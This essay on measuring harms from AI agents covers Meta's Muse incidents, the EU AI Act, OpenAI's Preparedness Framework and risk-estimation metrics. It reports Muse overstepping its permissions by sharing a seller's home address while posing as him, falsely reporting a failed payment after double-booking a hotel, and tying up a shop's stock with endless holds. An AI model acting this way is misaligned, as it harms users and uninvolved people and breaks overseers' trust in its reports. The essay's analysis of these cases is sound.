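The first cases of a new harm are also hard to find in logs. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out clusters that come from too few accounts, so a new problem doesn't appear until it affects enough people. The companies can look at individual conversations when they investigate abuse, but they need a reason to start an investigation.

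Finally, a log records the conversation but not what happens afterwards. Several examples have already come from Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report about Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. A buyer named Usman asked whether it was still available. Muse replied that it was, agreed on a price and gave him Robb's home address. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter, he got the message "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman waited 20 minutes and left, believing he had been writing to Robb.

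Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but told the Guardian that he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, and that Meta was investigating. Software that sorts conversations by topic would probably have classified the exchange as a friendly, successful sale, because the messages contain nothing alarming unless the reader knows that Robb was not home.

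In another case, the log would have been wrong. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Information, describes a journalist's attempt to book two nights at a California hotel with Meta's Muse agent. Muse reported that the payment had failed and that it had not charged the card, but the charge had gone through. It had also booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to save the journalist $408. Someone counting purchases from Muse's messages might have recorded none.

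Agents can also harm people who have never used them. The Verge had Muse hold ten second-hand luxury items on The RealReal, a resale site that reserves an item for 20 minutes at a time. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) reports that Muse renewed the reservations for hours without buying anything, so other shoppers could not buy the items. A single reservation is harmless, so only the shop would see the problem.

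Incident reports can fill some of these gaps because they start from the harm rather than the conversation. But all three Muse stories came from people who write about technology for a living. A tourist whose agent mistakenly booked two rooms would phone the hotel and probably tell nobody else. Published incidents are therefore as poor a guide to how often problems occur as Reddit posts about AI. To estimate how common they are, investigators would need reports from hotels, shops and banks, which see the problems whether or not the user complains.

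### A legal duty to foresee misuse

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to assess the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but could result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Providers must also update the assessment with data they collect after release and report serious incidents to the authorities.

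The record suggests that such a duty could help, because some of the worst failures involved risks that people already knew about. OpenAI employees had argued about emotional dependence in 2020, but the company still had no test for sycophancy in 2025. A legal duty gives employees something to cite when they raise a foreseeable problem.

The Act's approach fits general assistants badly, though. It mostly classes a system as high-risk by the purpose its provider states. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls Dots "always-on agents built to handle everything". No particular misuse can be defined for an agent with no particular purpose, and such an agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules unless its provider aimed it at one of the purposes the Act lists.

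### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Some AI companies have written rules for deciding which dangers could hold up a release. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. A model that scored too high in a category needed further safeguards.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks on April 15, 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, requires a tracked risk to be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself met these criteria. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying,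 and investigations of misuse.

The announcement does not specify which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The last criterion is the most likely, since propaganda works slowly and platforms can remove it. The influence operations that OpenAI has exposed had small audiences, which supports the company's decision.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion and to its wider approach, which the essay describes as "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized a different change, which was that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025), though he was glad overall to see an update.

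Google DeepMind, by contrast, later added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework. As Winsome Marketing quotes it, the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

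OpenAI's criteria are reasonable for choosing which capabilities to test, but risks that come from use will nearly always fail them. Fraud, cheating and unhealthy attachment all existed before AI, so they are hardly "net new", and they build up one person at a time. In April 2025, risks outside the framework were much less likely to stop a release. Nine days after the announcement, OpenAI began to release the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts. A test for persuasion would probably not have caught the problem, because the danger was that the model agreed with people too readily.

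### Slow adoption and rare disasters

These choices reflect a disagreement about whether companies and governments can wait to see how people use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who analyzed the election deepfakes of 2024, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that they mostly can. They distinguish between improving models, building products, and the much slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, insurers and managers insist on evidence.

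Narayanan and Kapoor expect harms to grow gradually enough for society to notice and adapt. They also think the best defenses against misuse usually lie outside the model. A request to write a marketing email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same sender has written to a million strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient over policies that restrict who may have powerful models.

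The other side argues that some harms are too severe to wait for the first case. If a model could help someone cause an epidemic, its maker would have to judge the danger from the model's capabilities, because usage data would reveal it too late. OpenAI reasoned this way when it released ChatGPT agent, a forerunner of Dots, in July 2025. The company wrote in its safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm, but it switched on the extra safeguards anyway.

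Several of the seven uses support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Nobody has found the feared flood of propaganda, and account takedowns did more to stop the campaign against Sanae Takaichi than ChatGPT's refusal to help with it. Clinics have not handed drug refills over to a model, even though it could draft them.

But adoption was fast where no organization stood in the way, as with students who used ChatGPT at home. A company can also change a product overnight when people already use it. The flattering update reached ChatGPT's users with no period of gradual adoption in which to notice the problem, and OpenAI adapted only after some people had come to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their claim about slow adoption concerns high-stakes work in organizations, and the cases from hospitals and offices are consistent with that narrower claim.

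The record is a poor test of the main argument for judging risk from capability. None of the seven forecast uses involves a rare catastrophe, so the failure of forecasts about propaganda or office work is little evidence about pathogens. Judging from capability makes more sense for rare events, because a harm that occurs once in a billion uses will not show up in any trial. Recent events also support this approach in one respect. In 2026, AI companies' models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests, so the harm came before release. An estimate that multiplied risk by the number of customers would have put that harm at zero.

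However, nobody finds out when a judgment based on capability is too cautious. If no one ever uses ChatGPT agent to make a pathogen, the safeguards may have worked or may never have been needed.

The two positions therefore suit different harms. A company can release in stages and correct its estimates as data arrive when a single case does small or reversible damage and cases are frequent enough to count. It has to rely on tests and expert judgment when even one case would be intolerable. Personal agents mostly belong to the first group, but not entirely, because they also attract attackers. Altman expressed the adaptation view at the launch of ChatGPT agent, saying that society would have to "build up defenses against attacks on AI agents", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* reports. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* (2025), he also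 warned that criminals might trick agents "in ways we can't predict" and advised people to give an agent only the access it needs.

### What is forecast for Dots and Muse

OpenAI forecasts that people will use Dots for errands. A Dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or find that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper and request a refund once the owner approves. It might also search for an apartment or rearrange volunteers' shifts. Forlini reports that OpenAI tests its agents on similar chores, such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. These uses are more modest and domestic than those investors predicted in 2022. OpenAI gives no figures for how many people will want each one.

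In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that Muse would help people improve their relationships, save time and money, and build businesses. He expects it to serve billions of people, and Meta is building capacity for more than a billion over the next few years.

By October 21, about a month and a half after Muse launched, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use, with more than a quarter of users shopping through Muse and spending over $200 per purchase on average. Meta knew more about the product than anyone, but it underestimated the scale. In the first week it had to ask Stripe, a payments company, to raise its credit limits because volumes were "above what any of us expected".

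These figures are ambiguous. If "people using Muse" means all 10 million, then 2.5 million have shopped with it, and one purchase each would total $500 million. If it means the 2.5 million who use Muse on a typical day, the total would be $125 million. Zuckerberg did not say how many purchases people made or how many they returned.

*Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal data that The Information saw a few weeks after the launch. Roughly a quarter of the weekly users therefore typed nothing to it. The studies of ChatGPT are based on users' messages, so the same method would miss work that an agent does before anyone asks.

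Meta's plans will affect what share of people spend money through Muse and whether that share can be measured. Meta intends to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the transactions it helps with, so it will earn more when people let the agent buy more. It also plans a version that runs on a sealed-off computer whose contents even Meta cannot see. This would protect users' privacy but prevent Meta from studying the conversations of people who choose that version.

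Payment records would survive such a change, and they are a better guide to harm than conversations. Each factor in the estimate corresponds to something a company could count.

| Factor | What to count | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People for whom an agent did something in a given week, whether or not they typed anything | OpenAI, Meta |
| Share | People who let the agent pay, and how much it may spend without asking | OpenAI, Meta |
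| Rate | Refunds, cancellations and disputed charges per 1,000 purchases | Banks, payment companies, shops |
| Severity | Money that people never recovered, and costs to people who do not use the agent | Banks, shops, marketplaces |

The rate needs a baseline, because people also book the wrong hotel and return purchases without AI. A shop could compare purchases by agents with purchases of the same goods by people. Companies should report all four numbers separately for people who joined at different times, since the Pro subscribers who tried Dots in September are unlikely to behave like the people who get it by default at work.

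How users approve actions also needs monitoring. In the United States, Dots subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans can approve purchases through a feature called Wallet. OpenAI had planned for hard-to-undo mistakes since its first web-browsing agent, and its *Operator System Card* describes confirmation prompts before important actions. A prompt protects people only if they read it. If users approve 99.9% of requests within a second, they have probably stopped reading, and the rate of harm measured among careful early users will underestimate the rate among everyone else.

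The people on the other side of an agent's transaction write no prompts, so their complaints would not appear in AI companies' usage data. Usman did not know he was dealing with an agent, so he could not have declined to. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses and let them take notes in meetings, so more people will deal with agents they did not choose. Marketplaces and email providers could count complaints from these people.
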